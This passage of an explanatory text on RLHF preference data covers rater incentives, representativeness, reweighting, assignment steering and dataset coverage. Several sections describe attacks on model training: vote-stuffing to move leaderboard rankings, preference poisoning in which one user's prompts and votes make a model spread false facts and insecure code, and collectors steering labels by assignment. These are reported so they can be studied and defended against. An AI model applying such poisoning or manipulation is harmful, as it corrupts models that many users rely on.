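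The simulations assume that manipulators can tell which anonymous models they are judging, and the team deliberately did not manipulate live rankings. The results therefore show how far votes could move a ranking, but they are not evidence that anyone has done this. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2 percent of them would be about 100,000. That is a lot for a group of enthusiasts but perhaps not for a company with money at stake.

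One of the team's proposed defences, inspired by Nauru's rule, gives less weight to wins by models that do poorly overall. It reduced the largest rise caused by added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The team also suggests requiring voters to log in and looking for people whose votes consistently help the same model. These measures make manipulation harder, but a group is still hard to detect if each member casts a few false votes among many honest ones.

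### One rater among thousands

A single rater, however, has almost no influence and so has little reason to misreport. Suppose 1,000 people judge the short-story replies in the same proportions as the original five. One false ranking then lowers B's Borda score by 0.0005, and it would take 200 such rankings for A to tie with B. A rater also doesn't know how the others will answer, which pairs he will see, or that the training method follows Borda scores. A contractor who never uses the finished model has even less reason to misreport.

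This is a good argument about isolated raters, but it applies less well to organised groups. A political party could recruit 200 of A's 600 supporters, and it would need only 20 if B's lead were 0.01 instead of 0.1. The recruits could follow a simple instruction, such as "always mark down the main rival", without understanding Borda's rule. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, a simple voting rule of this kind raised models by up to 15 places, compared with 20 for a method that recalculated the ranking before every vote. Cen and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour after reading a short description of the algorithm. An organised group can still misjudge what others will do, as A's supporters did when they helped the empty praise win.

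A single subject may also be judged by fewer people than the total number of raters suggests. On a team as small as InstructGPT's, one rater may supply most of the data on a subject that comes up rarely. Adding thousands of raters who judge other subjects does little to reduce that rater's influence there.

Users who give feedback can also steer a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could change how a feedback-trained model answered everyone. The changes included false facts, invented financial news and less secure code. This deliberate corruption of preference data, called preference poisoning, is closer to sabotage than to the short-story raters' lies. But it shows that one person's influence depends on how the developer uses the feedback, as well as on how many others give it.

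Developers can limit how much of the data on any subject comes from one person and look for accounts that vote alike, but they have no complete solution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. Some steering doesn't involve lying. When Fleisig and colleagues chose prompts to suit a favoured model, they added copies of real votes, changing only the mix of questions.

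## Whose judgments are collected, and who judges what

A developer can also change what a model learns by choosing whom to ask. The usual advice is to ask a representative group, but people mean at least four things by "representative". The raters might match a population's demographics, such as its mix of ages, or they might match its opinions. They might include members of every group, however small, or they might include the people the model will affect.

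Suppose a city is planning a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and must decide whether it should state a dose or refer people to a pharmacist. Seventy percent of the city's adults are under 65, and 60 percent of them want the chatbot to state the dose. Only 20 percent of older adults do, so overall support is 48 percent. The city considers three panels of 100 people.

| Panel | Under 65 | 65 and over | Support for stating the dose |
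|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited on a paid-survey website, with age quotas | 70 | 30 | 63% |
| Younger people, picked to match the city's view on this question | 100 | 0 | 48% |
| Equal numbers drawn at random from each age group | 50 | 50 | 40% |

The website panel matches the city's ages but not its opinions. Older people who take surveys online are unusually happy to get medical information from a computer, and 21 of the panel's 30 older members want to be told the dose. The all-younger panel matches the city's split of opinion on this question but has no older members to consult on the next one. The equal panel gives older and younger people the same weight, so it understates the city's support. Any of the three could also leave out care-home residents, who may never type a question but take doses that a nurse has looked up. If residents are 1 percent of adults, even a random sample of 100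 adults has a 37 percent chance of including none.

### What the raters are for

Which of these failures matters depends on why the developer is asking raters for judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

Under extension, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for. The best rater is whoever most reliably guesses what the developer would say, even if she isn't representative of any other group. The developer can overrule her whenever she guesses wrong.

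A developer that treats raters' judgments as evidence uses them to find something out. To learn whether a dose is correct, the developer should ask pharmacists. To learn whether a community would find a joke offensive, it can poll a representative sample of the community or ask a few people who know the community well.

When raters have authority, they work more like a small legislature. Their decision gives the company a reason to act even if the company thinks they are wrong. Coyne argues that a lone hired rater lacks this authority, but that a randomly chosen and representative group could have it if the company has agreed to let them decide. One objection is that the company still hires the raters, picks the values they judge by and chooses how to combine their answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. This shows that a company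 could give raters independence, but it hasn't done so if it can quietly discard their results. Coyne also accepts that companies seldom explicitly consent to let raters decide.

These roles also call for different quality checks. Golden questions suit extension, and agreement between raters is a good sign if they are applying the developer's standards or reporting facts. But a developer who wants to know what a population prefers should expect disagreement, and removing raters who disagree with the majority would remove some of the preferences the developer is trying to measure. Coyne recommends splitting the task, so that a developer might ask pharmacists about the dose and the public about the tone.

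### Customers, citizens or everyone affected

Before recruiting a representative sample, a developer has to decide whom it should represent. Customers are the easiest group to reach, and probably the right one for questions of style. Even then, the developer has to decide whether to give equal weight to each customer or to each use. Ouyang and colleagues took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers trying out earlier versions on an OpenAI website, and used at most 200 from each account. Without a limit, a few very active customers could have supplied much of the dataset.

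A model also affects people who never use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctors use the model, but a mistake in the notes harms the patients, and may also matter to the patients' families and insurers and to the hospital. A developer who surveyed only users would learn that doctors like short notes, and might never hear that patients want their own account of their symptoms included.

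Citizens are the natural target population for a government's chatbot, or for questions that a society would usually settle in public. This choice is harder to defend for a chatbot used in a hundred countries. Defining the population as "everyone affected" avoids national borders but sets no clear limit, and nobody can take a random sample from a population they can't list. Ziems and colleagues suggest looking first for people who have little say in the design, people whom the system is most likely to harm, and people who may benefit in ways the developer didn't plan. This is a sensible way to find overlooked groups, but it doesn't settle how much weight each group should get.

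### Who has been asked

The developers of two early projects published fairly detailed descriptions of their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects these descriptions in its survey of the documents behind six families of language models.

| | OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT | Anthropic's raters for its 2022 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
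| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree | More than 70% had one |
| Selection | Partly by agreement with the researchers | Mostly by how much work they did |

Both groups of raters were much younger and better educated than the general public. OpenAI's selection fits what Coyne calls extension, because the company looked for people who ranked answers as its researchers did. Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit and didn't remove those who disagreed, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But its raters were 68 percent white, and all were people willing to do small online tasks for pay.

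Developers now say much less. Chalkidis read documents published up to August 2025 and found that detailed reporting on how companies hired and trained raters came almost entirely from the early projects. Meta described reading and writing tests for Llama 2's raters, but not how many raters there were or who they were. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", without making clear whether these included preference data. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models contained no information about hiring. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that outside platforms hire and manage the workers. The documents that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, described earlier, are also short on detail.

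Chalkidis considers several explanations for this decline, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and tool use, and the growing use of AI-written feedback. Outsiders can't check whether a current model's raters resemble its users, let alone everyone it affects.

Some judgments also come from volunteers, who select themselves. Anthropic first trained its early reward models on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and on data from Wikipedia. Public projects such as Chatbot Arena, LMSYS-1M and WildChat collect feedback from people who come to try out language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the communities behind these three projects as narrow, and their conversations as mostly about coding and other tasks. When the same ranking method was applied to both datasets, GPT models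 did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and some open models did significantly better. The two groups also asked about different things, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to who was judging.

### What PRISM found

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models and score the answers. They matched the UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries, aiming for similar numbers from each region. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English and worked for an online platform, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

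People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked roughly the same question about whether God exists. But even when people asked the same thing, they preferred different answers. Model rankings also depended on where participants lived. Compared with their overall ranks, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of these shifts were probably due to chance, since rankings from random groups of 100 people varied a great deal, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual scores in PRISM can be inconsistent.

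The team then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Each panel picked the model its members had scored highest on average, and the team measured how much various groups liked that model. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of 100 men made worse choices for the US population than representative panels did.

In the US data, panels of 100 white people tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked slightly more than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white people liked them less. This may be because white people are the majority, and 100 of them give a more precise estimate of the majority's taste than a mixed panel of the same size. A developer who judged panels only by average satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave minorities out. Even the most popular model had only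 a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four shown.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A developer can ask people which principles a model should follow instead of asking them to compare answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this with 1,002 US adults. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

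The sample matched the country by age, gender, income and region. It didn't control for race, because the survey company's tools couldn't track it. The team also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is defensible if participants are there to provide evidence about good rules, but much harder to defend if their authority comes from representing the public, since a technology may affect people who have never heard of it.

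To choose among the statements, the team first used the votes to sort participants into two groups with similar opinions. It then calculated a score that Polis calls group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

For each statement *s*, this multiplies the share of each group *g* that agrees. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that 87 percent of each group supports scores 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller group support also has 87 percent support overall, but scores only 0.6. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the evenly supported statement would get in. The team chose that cut-off, which had no democratic basis, so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

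*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly answers this, since a large majority can't easily push a statement through against a smaller group. But it protects only groups that the sorting finds. If deaf people make up 1 percent of each of the two groups, they could all reject a statement and barely change its score. (In practice the public constitution paid more attention to disability than Anthropic's did.)

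The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the crowd workers' comparisons that taught both models to be helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well as the other on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to questions from US opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, from very conservative to very liberal. The team's explanation is that the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give political opinions more often. A developer who tested only whether the model's opinions matched the public's would have judged the process a failure, even though the model may have been doing what the public wanted.

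### Reweighting the raters you have

A developer with an unrepresentative group of raters can give some of them more weight. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, recruiting with quotas, and correcting any remaining imbalance by poststratification, which means weighting each group to match its share of the population.

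Suppose 100 raters compare two responses. Eighty are under 35 and 20 are older, but the target population is 40 percent under 35 and 60 percent older. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older rater gets 0.6/0.2 = 3.

| | Raters | Prefer response A | Weight | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80 | 56 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 35 and over | 20 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | | 46 |

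Weighting changes the winner. A had 62 percent of the votes but has only 46 percent after the correction. The estimate is also less certain than one from 100 raters should be, because it relies heavily on 20 people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 200, so the effective sample size is 100²/200 = 50. The 100 people therefore provided about as much information as 50 well-chosen ones would have. The margin of error is around 13 points, so this sample can't show which response the population prefers.

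Weighting also requires that the raters in each group have similar opinions to the people in that group who weren't asked. If the 20 older raters all came from a website for online work, and other older people like A much less, weighting counts each unusual opinion three times and the estimate is still wrong. If there are no older raters, there are no responses to weight.

Matching several attributes doesn't guarantee that every combination appears. A panel can be half women and half over 50 but consist entirely of older women and younger men. A developer could set quotas for combinations, but seven attributes with four categories each produce 16,384 combinations, which is more than the number of raters on most projects.

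Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared reweighting with sortition, the lottery method that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to pick members. They set quotas so that a panel of PRISM's raters would resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Their algorithm chose the lottery over panels meeting the quotas that maximised the chance of selection for the rater least likely to be picked, then for the next least likely, and so on.

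They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. One version learned from everyone's comparisons, weighted equally. Another weighted everyone's comparisons by each rater's chance of selection in the lottery. A third used only the comparisons of one 145-person panel drawn by the lottery. An AI judge then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*. The lottery-weighted version beat the equally weighted one 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent interval 50.6 to 53.4), and the panel version beat the equally weighted one 61.8 percent of the time (60.2 to 63.4).

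Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce a model closer to the public's values. The small gain from weighting fits this conclusion, but the much larger gain from the panel is hard to explain the same way. The team proves that weighting by selection chances gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if representativeness explained the gains, the two versions should have performed about equally well. The team drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. It also trained every version for the same number of steps, so the panel version saw each comparison about 20 times and the others saw each about twice. The versions ranked in the same order when the team trained the panel version for fewer steps, but the panel's larger gain could still be due to luck.

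The panel resembled the US population on seven attributes, but the quotas didn't cover country of residence. Only 56 of the 145 members lived in the US, and another 27 lived in the UK.

### From some raters and some issues to all

Even if the raters were a random sample, a developer would have each rater's views on only a few prompts, but would want a model that suits everyone on every prompt. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) uses machine learning theory to calculate how many judgments this takes. In its setup, a dataset is a random sample of pairs, each made up of one person and one yes-or-no issue. Training picks a pattern of answers to all the issues from those the model can learn. The question is whether a pattern that agrees with most of the sampled judgments also agrees with most of the population's.

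With probability at least 1 − δ, the two rates of agreement differ by no more than ε, for every pattern at once, if the number of judgments is at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *c* is a constant and *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of issues on which it could learn every possible combination of answers. A very flexible model can fit the quirks of the sample, so it needs more data. Halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many judgments. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample large enough for a city would also be large enough for the world.

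This is encouraging, but it depends on drawing the judges at random. If 40 contractors make 1,000 comparisons each, the 40,000 judgments still reflect only 40 people, and if those people share an outlook that is rare elsewhere, more comparisons from them won't reveal that it is rare. The prompts must also be drawn at random, with each issue weighted by how much it matters.

Agreement with the population is also an average. If the same 51 percent of people win on every issue, the best pattern agrees with 51 percent of judgments and the other 49 percent of people never get what they want, even if the sample is perfect. Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem for samples, which apply when issues have three or more possible outcomes. A developer must therefore still choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up, however many judgments it collects.

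### Honest raters and a steered model

Random sampling also requires that nobody chooses which person judges which issue. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows what can happen when a collector makes that choice. In the paper's setting, every rater answers truthfully and the training method is fixed. The collector decides only who judges what, and can't change how many items each person judges, how many people judge each item, or any demographic quotas for an item's judges.

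In their example, Alice and Bob can each judge the safety of one response, and there are two responses, one about health and one about politics. Alice tends to be strict about health and Bob about politics. Suppose each calls a response unsafe 80 percent of the time on their strict subject and 20 percent on the other. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the collector can expect 0.4 "unsafe" labels, compared with 1.6 if they swap. The swap doesn't change the number of responses per judge or judges per response, and if Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, it doesn't change the quotas either. But a model trained on the second set of labels will probably call more health and political responses unsafe.

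The collector doesn't need to know how people will judge the new items, only to predict it from their past judgments. Write *ŷ*ᵢₚ for the predicted judgment of person *i* on item *p*, and let *m*ᵢₚ be 1 if that person judges that item and 0 if not. To push the model's scores up, the collector chooses the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}\,\hat{y}_{ip} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_p m_{ip} = r_i, \quad \sum_i m_{ip} = k_p$$

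where *r*ᵢ is the person's workload and *k*ₚ is the number of judges the item needs. To push scores down, the collector minimises the same sum. Someone who is equally strict about everything is no use for this, because she will judge *r*ᵢ items wherever the collector sends her. The collector needs people whose strictness depends on the subject.

Liu and colleagues tested this on existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. They used each person's judgments of some items as that person's history, let the collector assign people to other items, and then looked up the judgments those people had given. They trained a model on the average judgment of each item, without identifying the judges, and tested it on new items. For comparison, they trained models on blind assignments, which met the same requirements but were made without using any judgments.

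The first dataset, DICES, contains judgments of whether a chatbot's replies are safe. In the smaller release, 104 people each judged 3 of 104 training items, with 3 judges per item and quotas for gender. The larger release had 144 people and quotas for combinations of gender and country. The collector tried to make a small language model classify more replies as unsafe.

| Test | Judgments used in training | Change in replies called unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
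|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller release, first split of the items | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller release, second split | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger release, 3 items per person | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger release, 9 items per person | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The size of the effect differed greatly between the two splits. In the first, the share of replies called unsafe rose from about 16 percent under the original two blind assignments to 72 percent. In the second, it rose from 0 to 5 percent, and whether that rise is statistically significant depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. With a different language model, the share rose by 37.0 points (28.3 to 46.1) in the first split and 2.4 points (0.04 to 6.8) in the second.

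Even the direction of the result for nine items per person is unreliable. Compared with the two blind assignments that the team tried first, the collector's assignment lowered the share by 5.5 points (−17.0 to 3.6). Compared with six others, it raised the share by 6.1 points. Almost all of the difference between these two results came from the choice of blind assignments.

Results were steadier in the second dataset, in which 48 people had rated how hazardous short road videos looked. The collector gave each person 18 of 288 videos, with three judges per video. Upward steering raised an image model's scores on new videos by 3.6 points out of 100 (2.4 to 4.9), and downward steering lowered them by 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4). These shifts are modest, but many videos scored near the middle, so the share scoring above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward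 steering. Giving each video six judges instead of three didn't prevent steering in either direction.

Steering works only if the collector knows how each person reacts to each kind of content. With intact rating histories, the models steered up and down ended up 7.0 points apart on the road videos. When the team shuffled each person's unusual ratings among the videos that person had rated, keeping their overall strictness the same, the gap disappeared, at −0.2 points (−1.0 to 0.4). The gap was 2.3 points when the collector could link only 16 past ratings to each person, and 4.9 points with 64. A company could therefore limit steering by hiding past judgments from whoever assigns the work, though it may also want that information to find experts.

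In theory, a collector who knows everyone's preferences can reverse a majority by choosing who judges which comparison. Liu and colleagues describe 27 people who rank three options and split 15 to 12 on each pair. If each person answers one comparison and each comparison gets nine answers, the collector can assign people so that the 12-person side wins any of the comparisons by 6 to 3, or so that the three results form a cycle. Larger majorities are harder to reverse. With nine answers per comparison, a 22 to 5 majority can still lose 5 to 4, but a 23 to 4 majority can't.

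The remedy with the best evidence is to limit the collector's choice of who judges what. The team fixed half of the assignments on the road videos by a rule that ignored judgments, and let the collector choose the rest. Everyone judged as many videos as before, but the gap between the models steered up and down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, a drop of 4.3 (3.5 to 5.1). With a second image model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5. Another rule grouped items by content and fixed how many each person judged from each group. This narrowed the gap on the road videos by about 1.6 points compared with arbitrary groups, but showed no clear benefit on DICES, where the groups may not have matched the subjects people disagreed about.

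Nobody has shown that a company has steered a model this way, and these experiments replayed old judgments instead of assigning real work. But similar sorting could happen unplanned if raters can choose their own tasks. People with strong views on a subject may pick it more often, and the counts of raters and judgments would still look normal. To rule this out, a company has to record how it assigned the work as well as who did it. Assigning all the work blindly would prevent deliberate steering, but chance could still affect the model. In the DICES test with nine items per person, models trained on different blind assignments disagreed on an average of 13 percent of new replies.

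## Testing whether a dataset covers its target domain

Suppose a company has collected 50,000 comparisons of a general-purpose chatbot's answers and wants to sell the trained model to care homes. A fifth of the questions there will be about medicines, but only 500 of the comparisons, or 1%, are. Even if the raters are honest, careful and representative of the residents, the company may not be able to learn from the data what a good answer about medicines looks like.

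Coverage is how well the collected comparisons include the prompts and responses that matter in the target domain. Prompt coverage depends on whether raters judged answers to the kinds of questions residents will ask. Response coverage depends on whether, for a given question, raters judged the kinds of answers the trained model will give. A dataset can have one without the other. For example, the company could buy 10,000 comparisons about medicines and still learn little if an old model wrote all the answers and the new one writes very differently.

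### Coverage as a ratio

The coverage coefficient for a topic is its share of real use divided by its share of the data. Medicines make up 20 percent of use and 1 percent of the data, so their coefficient is 20.

Suppose the reward model picks the worse answer 10 percent of the time on other topics and 50 percent of the time on medicines, where it is only guessing. Its error rate is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 10.4 percent on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent in the care homes. The usual test on held-out data barely reveals the problem because only one test item in a hundred is about medicines.

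If no topic has a ratio above *C*, the average error in use is at most *C* times the average error on the data. Here *C* is 20 and the average error on the data is 10.4 percent, so the limit is 208 percent, which rules nothing out. A high ratio shows that the error in use could be large, but it doesn't measure the actual error. The ratio also depends on how finely the company divides its topics. Medicines as a whole may have a ratio of 20 while blood thinners, which none of the 500 comparisons mention, have an infinite one.

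For responses, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest value of the same kind of ratio:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a policy gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and μ(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the source of the dataset's responses. If the source gives a response once in a thousand attempts and the trained policy gives it half the time, the ratio is 500. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to *C*√ε, where ε is the reward's average squared error on the dataset's own responses. With a ratio of 20, the developer would need a squared error 400 times smaller to get the same guarantee as with a ratio of 1.

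### Why direct preference optimisation needs fuller coverage

Full coverage requires the ratio to stay below some limit for every policy, including one that always gives the same strange answer. Partial coverage requires this only for policies close to the starting model, as measured by the KL penalty. Assuming the starting model wrote the dataset's responses, Song and colleagues prove that partial coverage is enough for ordinary RLHF but not for direct preference optimisation.

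Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, X, Y and Z. The starting model gives X and Y half the time each and never gives Z, so raters compare only X with Y, and 60 percent prefer X. With β at 1, the direct preference optimisation loss is lowest when X is 1.5 times as likely as Y. A policy that gives X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent meets this condition, and so does one that gives X 30 percent of the time, Y 20 percent and Z 50 percent. Both policies have the same loss because no comparison includes Z.

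The proof covers a harder case, in which the policy's implied scores are nearly right individually, not just in their differences. The policy might then give X 59.4 percent, Y 39.6 percent, and Z the remaining 1 percent. Since the starting model never produces Z, the KL penalty is infinite, which makes the policy infinitely bad under the standard training objective.

Ordinary RLHF avoids this because the policy writes its own responses during training and the KL penalty is computed on them. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 1, changing the policy can raise its average score by at most 2, so a KL penalty above 2 would always outweigh the gain. This safeguard is limited, because a policy within that bound could still give a particular reply half the time when the starting model gives it about once in 220 attempts, or about 109 times as often.

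These theorems describe the worst case. A real language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is never infinite, and a 1 percent chance of Z is harmless if Z is a decent reply. The theory still suggests a repair, which is to add a KL penalty on the policy's own fresh responses to direct preference optimisation. This needs no new human labels. When Song and colleagues tried it on a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and reduced the KL divergence from the starting model from 69 to 49.

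Missing responses can also cause the opposite problem, in which the model never learns to give a good answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that direct preference optimisation leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the dataset doesn't contain it. The theorem can't hold exactly for a language model, because all its responses depend on the same weights. Suppose three replies contain no detail, some detail and a lot of detail, and the model starts with a third of its probability on each. Raters compare only the first two and prefer some detail. A policy that learns a single weight for detail might move to 9, 24 and 67 percent. Both replies in the data become less likely, and the one nobody judged becomes the most likely. Song and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain why direct preference optimisation often lowers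 the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on whether residents wanted a lot of detail or just two sentences.

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, improving the preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. So comparisons between two poor answers about medicines are unlikely to teach a model to write a good one.

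*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a less demanding measure, which is how many times larger the reward's average squared error can be on the ideal model's responses than on the dataset's. This number can stay finite when the ratio of probabilities is infinite, because a weight learned from short replies also limits the error on long ones. But a developer can't calculate it from the data alone, since it depends on errors on responses nobody has judged.

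### When all the candidates are alike

A dataset can contain many prompts on a subject and still not show what people want, because the responses are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, a religious rater might pick the longer one, and the dataset would record only a preference for length.

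The team, mostly researchers at Meta, released the study in 2025 and later extended it. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help, and chose among four responses to each. The team had selected three by hand, one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing individual autonomy ("self-expression").

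The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to place the answers on the same scales. People in every country were spread widely over both scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner, which contained only 41 percent of people's scores.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which excluded the cases where people preferred what a model normally writes. Some of the spread may also come from non-attitudes, since a participant who clicked at random would score near the middle of both scales and could fall on either side of each midpoint. But the finding about the models doesn't depend on the survey. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on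 average, and at least one survival answer 30 percent of the time.

Generating more candidates in the same way helps slowly. If a model writes a traditional answer 4 percent of the time, a set of four independent answers contains one about 15 percent of the time. Making the model's word choice more random didn't reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways. The team instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither kind.

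To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and used four training methods to try to teach two Llama models each of the four values. With ordinary candidate responses, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The experiment shows that better candidates make a preference learnable, but an AI judge both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so human raters might not have expressed the preference as clearly.

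The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

Raters came from the same five countries as the survey and earned $28 to $90 an hour. They chose among four responses, usually over several turns of conversation, and explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. In the first turn, three responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default answer. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

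The method can itself leave gaps in coverage. Asking for diverse values leaves the model to determine what counts as diverse, and two fifths of the sets still had no traditional answer. The candidates may also be unlike anything the policy writes by default, the mismatch that produced the Portuguese-speaking model in an earlier example. Including a default answer in every first set, as Community Alignment does, reduces that risk.

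### A test in six steps

The care-home company could check its 50,000 comparisons as follows:

1. Write down the target domain.
2. Compare the data with real use, by category and with a trained classifier.
3. Count the comparisons in each slice, meaning each group of similar prompts.
4. Test the reward model on fresh human judgments, mostly from thin slices.
5. Use disagreement among reward models to find weak spots.
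6. Collect more comparisons there, retrain and repeat.

The written description should list the kinds of request the company expects and their likely shares, the languages, the length of conversations and whether the model will use other software. A line about tool use would have shown in advance what was missing from Claude 4's alignment data. Rare but dangerous requests should be listed separately. Questions about a suspected overdose might be one in a thousand, so their ratio could look acceptable even if the data contain only a few of them. The description will still omit any use the company hasn't thought of.

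### Comparing the data with real use

Next, the company can sort a sample of its prompts and a sample of real questions into the same categories and calculate the ratios. If it has no customers yet, it can run a pilot in a few homes, though homes that volunteer may not be typical.

Some evidence suggests that matching prompts to real use improves results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained the same model on comparisons for two sets of prompts: real ones from a public chatbot site and synthetic ones written by a language model. On new prompts from the site, training on the real ones gave higher scores. A large reward model was used in place of a human judge, so the researchers could measure exactly what the training was supposed to improve. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, fluctuated too much to show the difference. A company that relied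 on a general benchmark might therefore not notice that its prompts were a poor match for real use.

Categories reveal only the differences that somebody thought to look for. To find others, the company can train a classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the dataset or from real use. If it sees equal numbers of each and says that a prompt has probability *p* of coming from real use, the estimated coverage ratio is

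$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the classifier gives a prompt a 95 percent chance of coming from use, the prompt has a ratio of about 20, meaning that prompts like it are about 20 times as common in use as in the data. The company should read the prompts with the highest ratios instead of relying on the classifier's overall accuracy, which can be close to the 50 percent expected from guessing even when the data has far too few questions on one topic. Suppose questions about medicines make up 1 percent of the data and 20 percent of use, and the two don't differ in any other way. The best possible classifier would label medicine questions "use" and everything else "data", and it would be right only 59.5 percent of the time.

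The company can test responses the same way by using the current policy to generate answers to the dataset's prompts, then training the classifier to distinguish those answers from the recorded ones.

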